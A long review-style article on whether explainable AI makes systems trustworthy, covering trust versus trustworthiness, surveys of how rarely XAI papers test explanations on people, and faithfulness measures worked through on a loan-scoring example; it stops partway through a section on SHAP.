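# Trustworthiness claims for explainable AI and the evidence for them

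## What is claimed when explainable AI is called trustworthy?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that give people an account of why an AI system produced an output. It developed alongside machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a decision rule to past examples instead of a programmer writing the rule. For example, a bank can give an algorithm its records of which past borrowers repaid and which defaulted, and get a model that scores new applicants. The fitted rule may consist of millions of numbers, and nobody, including the bank's engineers, can tell from them why an applicant scored badly. Such a model is called a black box. Researchers, software vendors and public bodies have often said that explanations make black boxes trustworthy. This statement combines several claims that need quite different evidence.

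### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to get an explanation is to use an interpretable model instead of a black box. Its decision rule is simple enough by design for a person to read directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree (a branching series of questions) or a formula that adds up a few weighted points. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) points out, however, that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is arguably no more interpretable than other models.

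The alternative is to keep the black-box model and use a second procedure to explain it after the fact. Many of these post-hoc methods approximate the model's computation with a simpler one, so an explanation can be wrong about the model even when it is easy to understand.

Explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. For a refused loan applicant, it might show minus 30 points for two missed payments, minus 12 for a short employment record and plus 8 for income. A saliency map does the same for the pixels of an image and displays the scores as a heatmap. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) mentions a map over cancer images that highlights the name of the hospital, a sign that the model had picked up on where the image came from. A counterfactual explanation names a change to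 the input that would have changed the output. For example, the applicant would have got the loan if her income had been 4,000 dollars higher. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. Given the same loan file, a chatbot might write that the applicant's debts take half her income, that the bank's limit is 40 per cent, and that it therefore recommends refusal. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be one.

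As summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023), the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for an account of a system's mechanisms and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. Many papers use the two words interchangeably.

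### Trust and trustworthiness

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI wrote that "explicability is crucial for building and maintaining users' trust". Hinze (2022) repeats the line in *Peeking into the Black Box*, on the website of the software and information company Wolters Kluwer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) names trustworthiness as the primary objective of explainability. This is a different claim from the expert group's, because trustworthiness is a property of the system rather than an attitude of its users.

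Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the system that would make such trust deserved. Either can exist without the other. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) give the examples of a judge who puts great trust in a risk-assessment system that is in fact racist, and an elderly driver who refuses to trust a navigation system although he knows that it works reliably. Even specialists can confuse the two concepts. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out that a 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and others defines trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended, which describes trust.

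The difference matters in practice because people who trust a system too much follow it when it is wrong (overreliance), and people who trust it too little override it when it is right (disuse). The aim is calibrated reliance, which avoids both mistakes. Raising trust regardless of whether the system is right reduces disuse but increases overreliance.

Kästner and colleagues also define a system as trustworthy to a person in a context if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing so if she came to believe it. They deliberately use "works properly" in a broad sense, so a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody wrote fairness into the specification. The second condition makes trustworthiness relative to a person. A new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to the oncologist who has no insight into it.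 An explanation can give the oncologist the missing justification, so on this account it can add to trustworthiness even if her trust doesn't change. Kästner and colleagues present this as a theoretical point that needs no experiment. However, the point depends on the explanation being accurate, since only accurate explanations justify anything, and experiments are needed to establish whether a given explanation is accurate.

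### The contract view

Saying that a system "works properly" doesn't specify what it is supposed to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) specifies this with a contract, an explicit or implicit statement of what the model will do in a given use. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The contract may concern accuracy, privacy, security or equal treatment by race, and a model can keep one contract while breaking another. For example, a credit model might predict defaults well enough for the bank and still treat two groups of applicants differently.

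On this view, a person trusts a model only if she thinks well of it and accepts vulnerability to what it does, which means she sees some bad outcome as possible. A loan officer who relies on a credit score risks a default, and the applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate than she deserves. Jacovi and Miller conclude that experiments which simply ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nothing is at stake.

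Trust is called warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a loan officer trusts a credit model because its screens look polished. A firm with a large budget may well produce both polished screens and a good model, so her trust may turn out well. It is still unwarranted, because she would go on trusting the model if someone damaged it and left the screens alone. One can test for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, changing how good the model is (by handicapping it, say, or replacing it with an oracle), and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, when the model's real incapacity causes it.

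Ferrario and Loi accept much of this but find two gaps. A causal link between a model's quality and an officer's trust does not determine how much the officer should trust the model. The officer's trust might rise and fall with the model's quality and still be far too high throughout.

Ferrario and Loi's other objection concerns what people are trusting. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that does no better than chance overall, until an explanation reveals that it is right more often on certain kinds of case. The user can then rely on it for those cases and ignore it for the rest. Ferrario and Loi reply that the model is as unreliable as before, and that at best the user and model together have improved. They define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. On that definition, an officer who uses explanations to check suspicious scores is monitoring the model more and so trusting it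 less. Explanations may still support the public's trust in the officer and model together, and may do so precisely because the officer does not trust the model completely. This argument depends on how trust is defined. If trust is willingness to depend on a system, an officer can check the system's work and still trust it. On either definition, explaining a score does not make it more accurate.

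The explanation method also needs a contract that states what it is for. In *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say*, Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2023) observe that a method designed to tell applicants what they must change to get a different decision gives no assurance about which features mattered most, or about errors in the model. They found that the papers introducing SHAP, a well-known feature attribution method, and counterfactual explanations concentrate on mathematical properties, and that neither sets out a limited range of uses. Critics have since faulted both methods for failing to guide people's actions, although their inventors had not clearly promised that they would. Without a stated use, users cannot say what a method has failed at, and its defenders can always say it was meant for something else.

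### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Much of the field assumes that explanations raise trust. Kästner and colleagues call this the explainability-trust hypothesis, which states that "explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder". They quote a dozen papers that assert some version of it, and a smaller group that speaks more carefully of "appropriate" trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of writing on AI ethics, found the same general assumption and little discussion of whether the explanations were accurate. The assumption may appeal partly because it is convenient. *Contextual Trust* (2023) cites researchers who use explanation and transparency as stand-ins for trust because trust is hard to formalise and quantify. It objects that people who cannot say what trust is should not claim that explanations guarantee it.

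Experiments on whether explanations increase trust have given mixed results, and Kästner and colleagues suggest reasons to expect this. A person who already trusts a system fully cannot trust it more. A person who cannot follow an explanation, or cannot use it to judge the system, has no reason to change her mind. Sometimes the explanation also reveals a fault in the system, which may lower her trust.

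That last case calls into question whether raising trust was a sensible aim, because a good explanation of a bad system should lower trust. The saliency map that lights up on the hospital's name is a good explanation because it correctly exposes a model that has learned the wrong thing, and a doctor who trusted the model more after seeing it would have misread the map. Jacovi and Miller therefore restate the purpose of XAI to include increasing distrust in untrustworthy systems as well as trust in trustworthy ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) similarly observes that when an explanation alerts users to a system's limits, the resulting drop in trust is a success if the aim was for users to know when to withhold trust, though it is a failure if the aim was to raise it.

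Explanations can also raise trust in a bad system without stating anything false. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everybody else will pass. They presented its predictions with correct but irrelevant material, such as the model's overall accuracy, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. People who saw all of this material trusted the model more than people who saw almost none. A rise in trust after an explanation is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the explanation worked, because one also has to know how good the system was.

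Companies and legislators who say that explanations "build trust" may be hoping for different things. A company that wants customers to use its product benefits from their trust whether or not the product deserves it. Legislators mostly want people to trust reliable systems and avoid unreliable ones.

### One sales sentence taken apart

A vendor might advertise, "Our explainable model gives loan officers decisions they can trust." Here "can" may mean that officers will feel able to trust the decisions or that they would be right to. To justify the slogan, the vendor has to defend at least six claims.

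The explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model does. If it gives missed payments as the main reason for refusing a loan, missed payments must have been the main factor in the model's score. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks. Loan officers will see missed payments as a good reason to refuse, whether or not the model used them.

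An explanation also has to be stable. The officer should not get different reasons for the same file because the software drew a different random number, or because someone corrected a postcode that doesn't affect the score. Stability is of little use without faithfulness, because a program that printed "missed payments" under every refusal would be perfectly stable and often wrong. If the bank retrains its model on new data and the reasons change, the explanation method may be unstable, or it may be correctly reflecting a change in how the model works.

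Officers have to understand what they see. NIST's four principles for explainable AI (2021) require that individual users can understand an explanation and, separately, that it is faithful, meaning that it correctly reflects the process behind the output. Understanding also varies with the audience. Gilpin and colleagues note that a saliency map on a radiology image may make sense to a doctor but very little sense to the patient.

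Next, the officers' trust has to be warranted, in the sense above. They must also make better decisions with the explanation than without it, which the earlier conditions don't guarantee. An officer may understand a faithful explanation, rightly trust a good model, and still make the same decisions she would have made from the score alone.

The last claim is that explanations make unfairness visible. The sales line does not mention this, but buyers are likely to infer it from the word "explainable", and applicants have the most to lose if it is false. An explanation of one refusal may not reveal a pattern across thousands. In Correll and colleagues' bar exam study, none of the 83 participants fully worked out that the model used only race and gender. The researchers had deliberately left out the feature attributions that would have revealed this rule, so the result shows that an explanation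 screen can hide such a rule, but not that a better explanation would have failed.

| Claim | What would count as a test | Does the test need people? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | Change the features that the explanation ranks as important and see whether the score moves as it should; or explain a model whose rule the tester already knows | No |
| The explanation is stable | Explain the same application again with a new random seed, with a trivial edit, and after retraining, then compare the reasons | No |
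| People understand it | Ask loan officers to predict the model's output on new applications, with and without explanations | Yes |
| Their trust is deserved | Make the model better or worse without announcing it, and see whether officers' trust follows and settles at a fitting level | Yes |
| They decide better | Compare officers' decisions on loans with known outcomes when they work alone, with the score only, and with score and explanation | Yes |
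| Unfairness becomes visible | Plant a discriminatory rule in one model and not in another, and see whether people can identify the biased one from the explanations | Yes, although a computer can check whether the explanation ranks the planted feature highly |

The first two tests are easier to run than the others because researchers don't need to recruit loan officers for them. Passing them is no evidence for the other four claims, since an attribution can describe the model exactly and still be of no use to the person reading it.

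### What no test of an explanation can settle

Passing all six tests would still not show that a vendor's system is trustworthy in the full sense. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists explainability alongside validity and reliability, safety, security, resilience, accountability, transparency, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the others. Engineers can investigate whether a credit model predicts defaults accurately or leaks applicants' data, but they do so by testing the model itself. Other parts of trustworthiness cannot be tested at all.

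One claim is that explainable AI supports accountability, which *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) describes as knowing who is responsible for an AI system's decisions and having mechanisms to step in when they do harm. If a bank refuses an applicant and she complains, a faithful attribution can help establish what drove her score, but not whether the officer, the bank or the vendor has to answer for it, or whether anybody has the power to reverse the decision. Those depend on laws, contracts and the bank's own procedures.

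Fairness is also partly a matter of choice. An explanation may reveal that a model relies on postcode, but whether that is unfair depends on how fairness is defined. Jacovi and Miller note that the formal measures (similar treatment of similar individuals, equal approval rates across groups, equal error rates) capture different aspects of fairness and that no solution satisfies them all. In a draft on AI risk, NIST (2021) put fairness, accountability and justice among the values that nobody can measure consistently across domains, because they depend so much on context.

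Trust between people also has a moral side. Most of this literature borrows its account of trust from organisational psychology. As Visser and colleagues describe that account, a person is trustworthy if they have ability, benevolence towards the one who trusts them, and integrity towards principles that the other accepts. Tests of a credit model can assess something like ability, but it is not obvious how a scoring formula could have benevolence or integrity. An applicant who wonders about these is asking why the lender built the model and whether it considered her interests. An explanation also cannot show that a bank should be using a model for this decision at all. Bigdeli et al. (2025) argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that even in the best case, explainability does not justify the use of an AI system.

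## How often are the claims tested?

Most researchers who propose or use explanation methods do not test them on people. Across all counts of the literature, the share of papers with a human study ranges from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent, though the lowest figure is almost certainly too low.

### The figure of 0.7 per cent

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian for three months to search Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints. They looked for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". After excluding reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English, they had 18,254 papers.

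They then kept only the papers whose title or abstract had a word for people ("human", "user", "end-user") just before a word for testing ("experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback", "interview"). That left 253 papers. Three people scored each one, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 reported an experiment in which people evaluated the explanation method. Those 128 are 0.7 per cent of 18,254.

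The scoring of the 237 papers is the most reliable part of this work. Even among papers whose abstracts mention both people and testing, 46 per cent had no human experiment. Some of their authors argued that a model explainable by design doesn't need one. Others compared their explanations with labels people had written earlier, or used human data only to train the model. Not all of them had promised a test, since a phrase like "human feedback" can refer to training data.

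The 0.7 per cent figure is much weaker, because it counts the 18,001 papers that the second search did not pick up as having no human study, though nobody scored them. A paper that described an experiment only in its body was counted as having none. The list of testing words also omits "study", so an abstract containing "we ran a user study with forty nurses" would not have matched. Suh and colleagues write that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 papers that do not mention humans provide human evidence. Their data cannot support this, because all 128 papers with human experiments came from the group that does mention humans.

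Suh and her colleagues answer the objection that their search was too narrow by saying that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent. But nothing in their method limits the error to a factor of ten. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works, that the team had expected 30 or 40 per cent. The result may be so much lower because the field is in a worse state than its members think, or because the search missed most of the relevant papers.

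### Why other counts are higher

Nauta and others (2023) reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences. According to Suh and colleagues' summary of the results, one in five papers tested its method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that look sensible.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent count, covering 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences. It used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. According to the model's answers, 77 per cent of the papers mainly proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11 per cent claimed to include a user study, and 11 per cent formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability.

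The remaining 44 per cent did not necessarily neglect a test they needed, because half of the 617 papers mainly concern models that are interpretable by construction. Such a model is its own explanation, so in principle the explanation cannot be unfaithful to the model. Whether people can understand it is still an open question that can only be answered by testing it with people.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the language model's work by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88 per cent). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. There was also only roughly one check for each kind of question, so the checks provide almost no evidence of how well the model spotted user studies. An error rate of 12 per cent on that question could greatly change a reported share of 11 per cent. But a user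 study is easy to recognise in a paper, and the share of papers with one stayed between 9 and 11 per cent across the six conference editions. When the team applied the same procedure to smaller sets of papers from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference in 2025, the share was 19 to 20 per cent at both, close to what Nauta and others found.

The keyword search probably missed many user studies. Eleven per cent of 617 papers is about 65, and a fifth of 300 is 60, so these two samples of just over 900 papers in total contain about as many user studies as Suh and colleagues found in more than 18,000. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which their count left out.

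Leading conferences are not typical of the whole literature. Many researchers apply an existing explanation method to a practical problem, and they seem to test even less. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) examined 187 application papers from 2016 to 2022 that used a post-hoc method and described a model as explainable or interpretable. They searched only for papers that referred to SHAP or to LIME, another feature attribution method, which fits a simple model around a single case. In 81 per cent of the papers, the researchers had not evaluated the explanations at all, either on people or by computer.

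Evaluation was more common in papers that proposed a new explanation method (16 of 49) than in papers that only ran the SHAP software (10 of 102). Mainali and Weber argue that earlier tests of SHAP by other researchers are not enough, because the quality of these methods varies with the application and a good result on one problem does not carry over to the next.

| Count | Papers | Method | Result |
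|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with XAI terms in the title or abstract | Keyword search for human testing, then three scorers for each of 253 papers | 0.7% had a human study |
| Nauta and others | 300 from leading AI conferences | Systematic review | 1 in 5 tested with users; 1 in 3 had only anecdotes |
| Mainali and Weber | 187 applications of post-hoc methods | One author read the full texts | 81% had no evaluation of the explanations at all |
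| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine learning conferences | Language model answered questions about each paper's claims | 11% claimed a user study; 56% claimed a faithfulness test |

The share of human studies across the whole literature is therefore probably several times 0.7 per cent, but well below one in five. Measuring it properly would require reading a random sample of the 18,254 papers in full, which no one has done.

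### What a user study is worth

All of these counts give a poor user study the same weight as a good one. Of the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' test, 13 did not report how many people took part. Several relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to judge systems meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some authors asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable. Others compared their method with an explanation that contained grammatical errors or obvious mistakes in logic. The 0.7 per cent figure understates how common human studies are in the field, but many of the 128 papers behind it provide little evidence.

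Even better user studies would leave some questions open. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations and found that user studies often contradict one another. They blame this partly on researchers reusing questionable procedures from earlier papers or inventing their own, and paying little attention to the setting in which people will use the explanation. They add that researchers rarely consider the quality of the underlying model, which can skew the results.

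A more basic problem with asking people for their opinion is that an explanation can persuade them that they understand a system when they do not. They may then report that they understand it well but perform poorly when tested. A loan officer who finds an explanation convincing has shown only that it is plausible, because she has no independent way to see what the model did.

Sokol and Vogt therefore want researchers to test the parts of an explanation system separately. Researchers can mostly use computation to check whether missed payments drove a credit score, but they need user studies to find out whether officers understand a bar chart of the reasons. This division also offers a partial defence of the papers that Suh and colleagues scored as failures, because someone who finds a better way to compute a type of explanation that has already been thoroughly tested may not need to test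 it on people again. Sokol and Vogt think this applies to counterfactual explanations, for which researchers need only show that a new algorithm's output is correct and suits the domain. But they also warn that the results of user studies tend not to hold outside the setting of the study, and this limits how much researchers can rely on old experiments to support a new method.

Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. In 2025 a group of them met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to design experiments that others could reuse. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports that one participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for judging XAI systems across 160 publications, with many overlapping terms and synonyms. Another participant, Nava Tintarev, noted that the field has few replications. With so many measures and so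 few replications, researchers can easily publish a favourable result that others would find hard to overturn.

The seminar's participants proposed that researchers first check whether an explanation is faithful and stable, and only then study its effect on users, since there is little point in measuring how well people understand a false account. They said user studies should record both what people think they understand and what they can show they understand. They also cautioned that at least one widely used trust questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust.

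### What users of the methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project, excluding nine others who had worked only with interpretable models. About 71 per cent of the 34 worked in universities and 18 per cent in industry, so the answers describe research practice more than commercial practice.

Among them, 58.8 per cent aimed to enhance trust, and the same share aimed to understand patterns in data. Slightly fewer wanted to debug or improve a model, and only three mentioned complying with regulations. Convenience played a large part in their choice of method. 52.9 per cent chose one because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1 per cent because it was popular. Only 29.4 per cent cited rigorous research behind the method.

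When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, 35.3 per cent of respondents said they had used a quantitative measure and 11.8 per cent a user study. Eight people (23.5 per cent) had not checked. Five expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what they already believed, and the other three were unsure. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was one of the two most common difficulties respondents reported, at 44.1 per cent.

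The most common check, also at 44.1 per cent, was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge. This mostly tests whether the explanations are plausible. For the cancer model that had picked up on the hospital's name, an accurate saliency map would look wrong to a radiologist because it would highlight the name. A researcher who keeps the explanations that experts agree with would instead keep an inaccurate map that highlights the tumour.

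Even so, about three quarters of the respondents said the methods had helped them reach their goals, 44.1 per cent significantly and 32.4 per cent moderately. One person said the methods had not helped at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that some practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanation tools they misunderstood and misused.

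How much weight these reports deserve also depends on what the explanation was for. A developer who uses an attribution to find a bug can fix the bug and check whether the model improves. If it does, the benefit is real even if she never measured faithfulness. Someone who wanted to increase trust may report success because trust went up, whether or not the model was trustworthy. The published results do not separate the two groups.

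### Reform or replacement

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, building methods before deciding what they were for. As a result, many of its claims are not falsifiable, meaning that no experiment could show them to be wrong. For example, no result can contradict the claim that a method extracts "human-understandable concepts" from a model if the researcher never defines what counts as a concept. The same is true of the vague claim that a method "helps trust". Counterfactual explanations are easier to test, because anyone with access to the credit model can raise the applicant's income by 4,000 dollars and see whether the decision changes.

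They want authors to state who an explanation is for and what it should achieve, and to make claims that a test could refute. They also want authors to test the method with people in its intended setting, or with a measure that others have already validated for the task. They do not ask anyone to stop developing methods.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with nearly fifty authors, goes further and calls for abandoning the XAI programme. Its criticism is limited to post-hoc explanations of complex models that are meant to win users' trust. Part of its argument concerns explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model matches the black box completely, the black box is no longer opaque and needs no explanation. If it does not match, someone needs a third model to explain the mismatch, then a fourth, and so on.

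The second half of this dilemma is weak. A tester can measure how often two models agree without explaining every disagreement, and an approximate account with a known error rate may be good enough for some purposes. The first half depends heavily on the paper's definitions, which do not count a completely faithful second model as XAI. The charge against XAI is therefore also hard to falsify, because any method that succeeded would no longer count as XAI, and only methods of doubtful faithfulness would remain.

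The paper also considers whether having experts check the explanations would be enough. It compares this to repairing the walls of a house with faulty foundations, and argues that experts who approved an unfaithful explanation would only lend authority to a mistake. This is true of unfaithful explanations, but it is a reason to give up on all explanations only if nobody can tell which ones are faithful.

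The authors propose that experts test and certify what AI systems produce, instead of users being given explanations. Doctors prescribe acetaminophen (paracetamol) because trials show that it works, although scientists do not fully understand how. The authors concede that expert panels would bring biases and could slow deployment. A lender needs to know that its model predicts defaults well, but a refused applicant cannot learn from a certificate of good performance why the lender turned her down or whether her case was one of the model's errors.

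Defenders of the field can point out that working methods in machine learning have often come before theory. For example, engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone could say why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond that those engineers could see their progress in rising accuracy on shared benchmarks, whereas explainability research has no comparable signal. But 76 per cent of the papers in their own survey claimed to demonstrate a concrete effect, such as debugging a model or exposing a spurious correlation. If those demonstrations hold up, the field has some evidence of progress, though no common benchmark for comparing it.

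Another reply is that much of the research involves no promise to users. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, and researchers can pursue it as basic science. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* accepts it, and even LIME and SHAP, as tools for developers. Suh and colleagues also accept that papers using explanations for scientific discovery may not need broad user studies, but believe such papers are a small minority.

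This reply is fair to the individual papers, but it changes the overall numbers little. Mechanistic interpretability accounts for 19 per cent of the 617 conference papers. Even if none of those papers contains a user study, excluding them raises the share of papers with a user study only from 11 to about 13 per cent. The exemption also covers only the researchers' own claims, so a vendor who cites their work as proof that loan officers can trust a product still has to test the product with loan officers.

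## Can an explanation's truth to the model be measured?

The usual test of faithfulness is to alter the features an explanation names and see how the model's score changes. Researchers have developed many different measures from this test, and two of them can give opposite results for the same explanation.

### Three measures of faithfulness

Let x be an input and s(x) the model's score for the output being explained. An explanation may name a set of features R as important, or it may be a feature attribution φ. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three measures from the literature.

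Sufficiency keeps only the features in R and records how much of the score disappears:

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

A low value is good, because it means that the named features are enough to produce most of the score. Comprehensiveness deletes R instead and keeps the rest:

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

Here a high value is good, because it means the score depended on the named features. DeYoung and others introduced both measures in 2020 for text, where the tester can simply delete words. In a loan file, the tester has to replace a deleted value, for example with zero or the average for all applicants.

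Infidelity, which Yeh and others proposed in 2019, applies to attributions. The tester draws a random change I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change in score that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity(φ) = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The term φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by how much the feature changed and adds up the results. An infidelity of zero means that every prediction was exact for the changes the tester chose to try.

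### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose a bank's model has three yes-or-no features: a missed credit card payment (x₁), a missed car loan payment (x₂) and a short employment record (x₃). Its risk score is

s = 0.6·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₃

A missed payment of either kind adds 0.6 to the score, and a second one adds nothing more. A short employment record adds 0.3. An applicant with all three has the input (1,1,1) and a score of 0.9. Deleting a feature sets it to 0.

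One explanation names only the card payment, {1}, and another names only the employment record, {3}.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, card payment | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| {3}, employment record | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness favor different explanations here, and both results are correct. The card payment is the better explanation by sufficiency because it alone produces two thirds of the score, more than the employment record does. But removing it has no effect, because the missed car loan payment still adds 0.6. The employment record is the better explanation by comprehensiveness because it is the only single feature whose removal lowers the score.

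Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, give a third answer. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a model, imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order and noting how much the score rises when each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. If v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present, and there are n features in all, the value of feature i is

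φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. In the bank's model, the card payment adds 0.6 if it arrives before the car loan payment and nothing if it arrives after, so its value is 0.3. The car loan payment gets 0.3 by the same reasoning. The employment record always adds 0.3, so no feature ranks above another, and the three values sum to the score of 0.9.

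These Shapley values can have a higher or lower infidelity than another attribution, depending on which changes the tester tries. If the tester deletes one feature at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.3. The attribution (0, 0, 0.3) predicts these falls exactly, while the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.06. If the tester always deletes both missed payments together, the score falls by 0.6. The Shapley values predict this fall exactly, while the other attribution predicts no fall and has an infidelity of 0.36.

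The verdict also depends on which output the explanation is about. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.5. Applicants with a missed payment score 0.6 or 0.9, and those without one score 0 or 0.3, so the employment record can never change the decision. It therefore belongs in an explanation of the score but not in an explanation of the refusal. If the tester computes Shapley values for the decision (1 for a refusal, 0 for an approval) instead of the score, each missed payment gets one half and the employment record gets zero. An applicant who read the attribution for the score might spend two years building up an employment record and be refused again.

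### Choosing what to test

Measures can disagree like this even when the model is not unusual. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and three attributions, each of which ranks best on a different one of the three measures. They argue that each such measure is one way to complete an incomplete requirement. "The explanation must accurately represent the model" cannot be tested until somebody specifies what the explanation means as a claim about the model. A list of features alone is ambiguous, because it may mean that the score depends on these features or that these features are enough to produce it.

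They describe a test of faithfulness in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts as agreement, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, including the four below. Faithfulness correlation is similar to infidelity but only requires larger attributions to go with larger changes in the score.

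| Measure | What the explanation is taken to claim | Inputs compared with the original | What counts as agreement | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The attribution predicts how far the score will move | Inputs with random changes | Predicted and actual changes are close | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Attributions rise and fall with the effect on the score | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Sets with larger total attribution cause larger drops | Correlation |
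| Comprehensiveness | The score depends on the named features | The input without them | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | The named features are enough to support the score | The input with nothing else | The score stays high | One comparison |

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between measures must be justified by how the explanation will be used, including its purpose and any rules that govern it. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants. In the bank example, a developer who wants to know whether the model uses employment records at all has good reason to delete that feature and see whether the score changes. An applicant who wants to know what to correct needs to hear about both missed payments, because correcting only one would not help her. Neither {1} nor {3} contains this information, regardless of how they score.

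Other researchers have drawn harsher conclusions from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Miró-Nicolau and others, which found that some of the measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote Azzolin and others (2025), who doubt that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for graph neural networks, which process data about connections such as chemical bonds.

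The reply to this is that two measures can disagree because they measure different things, as height and weight do, without either being unreliable. This is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, since the bank example contains no noise or error. But any particular measure could still be unreliable. It may give erratic results when repeated, or fail to tell good explanations from random ones, and Shanklin and colleagues' framework does not test for either problem.

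Their claim that the measures share one standard of accuracy also results partly from what they left out. The framework admits only tests based on the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Someone who thinks an explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's internal computation holds a different standard, and the framework excludes tests of it. The authors acknowledge this limit.

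A vendor can try eight measures and report only the best result, even if every choice can be justified. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and explain their choices. This would make selective reporting harder, especially if evaluators had to commit to their choices before seeing the results.

### Deleted features and unfamiliar inputs

All of these tests depend on how the model responds to altered inputs, some of which are unlike anything in its training data. If a tester sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves her large mortgage in place, the file may describe a kind of applicant the bank has never had. Nothing in the model's training determined what score such a file should get. A large drop in the score might mean that income was important, or only that the altered file was unlike the training data. Shanklin and colleagues note that such inputs can distort the results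 of faithfulness tests.

One remedy is to average over realistic values instead of inserting a zero. In theory this is what SHAP does. It sets v(S) to the model's expected output among cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X agrees with x on S]

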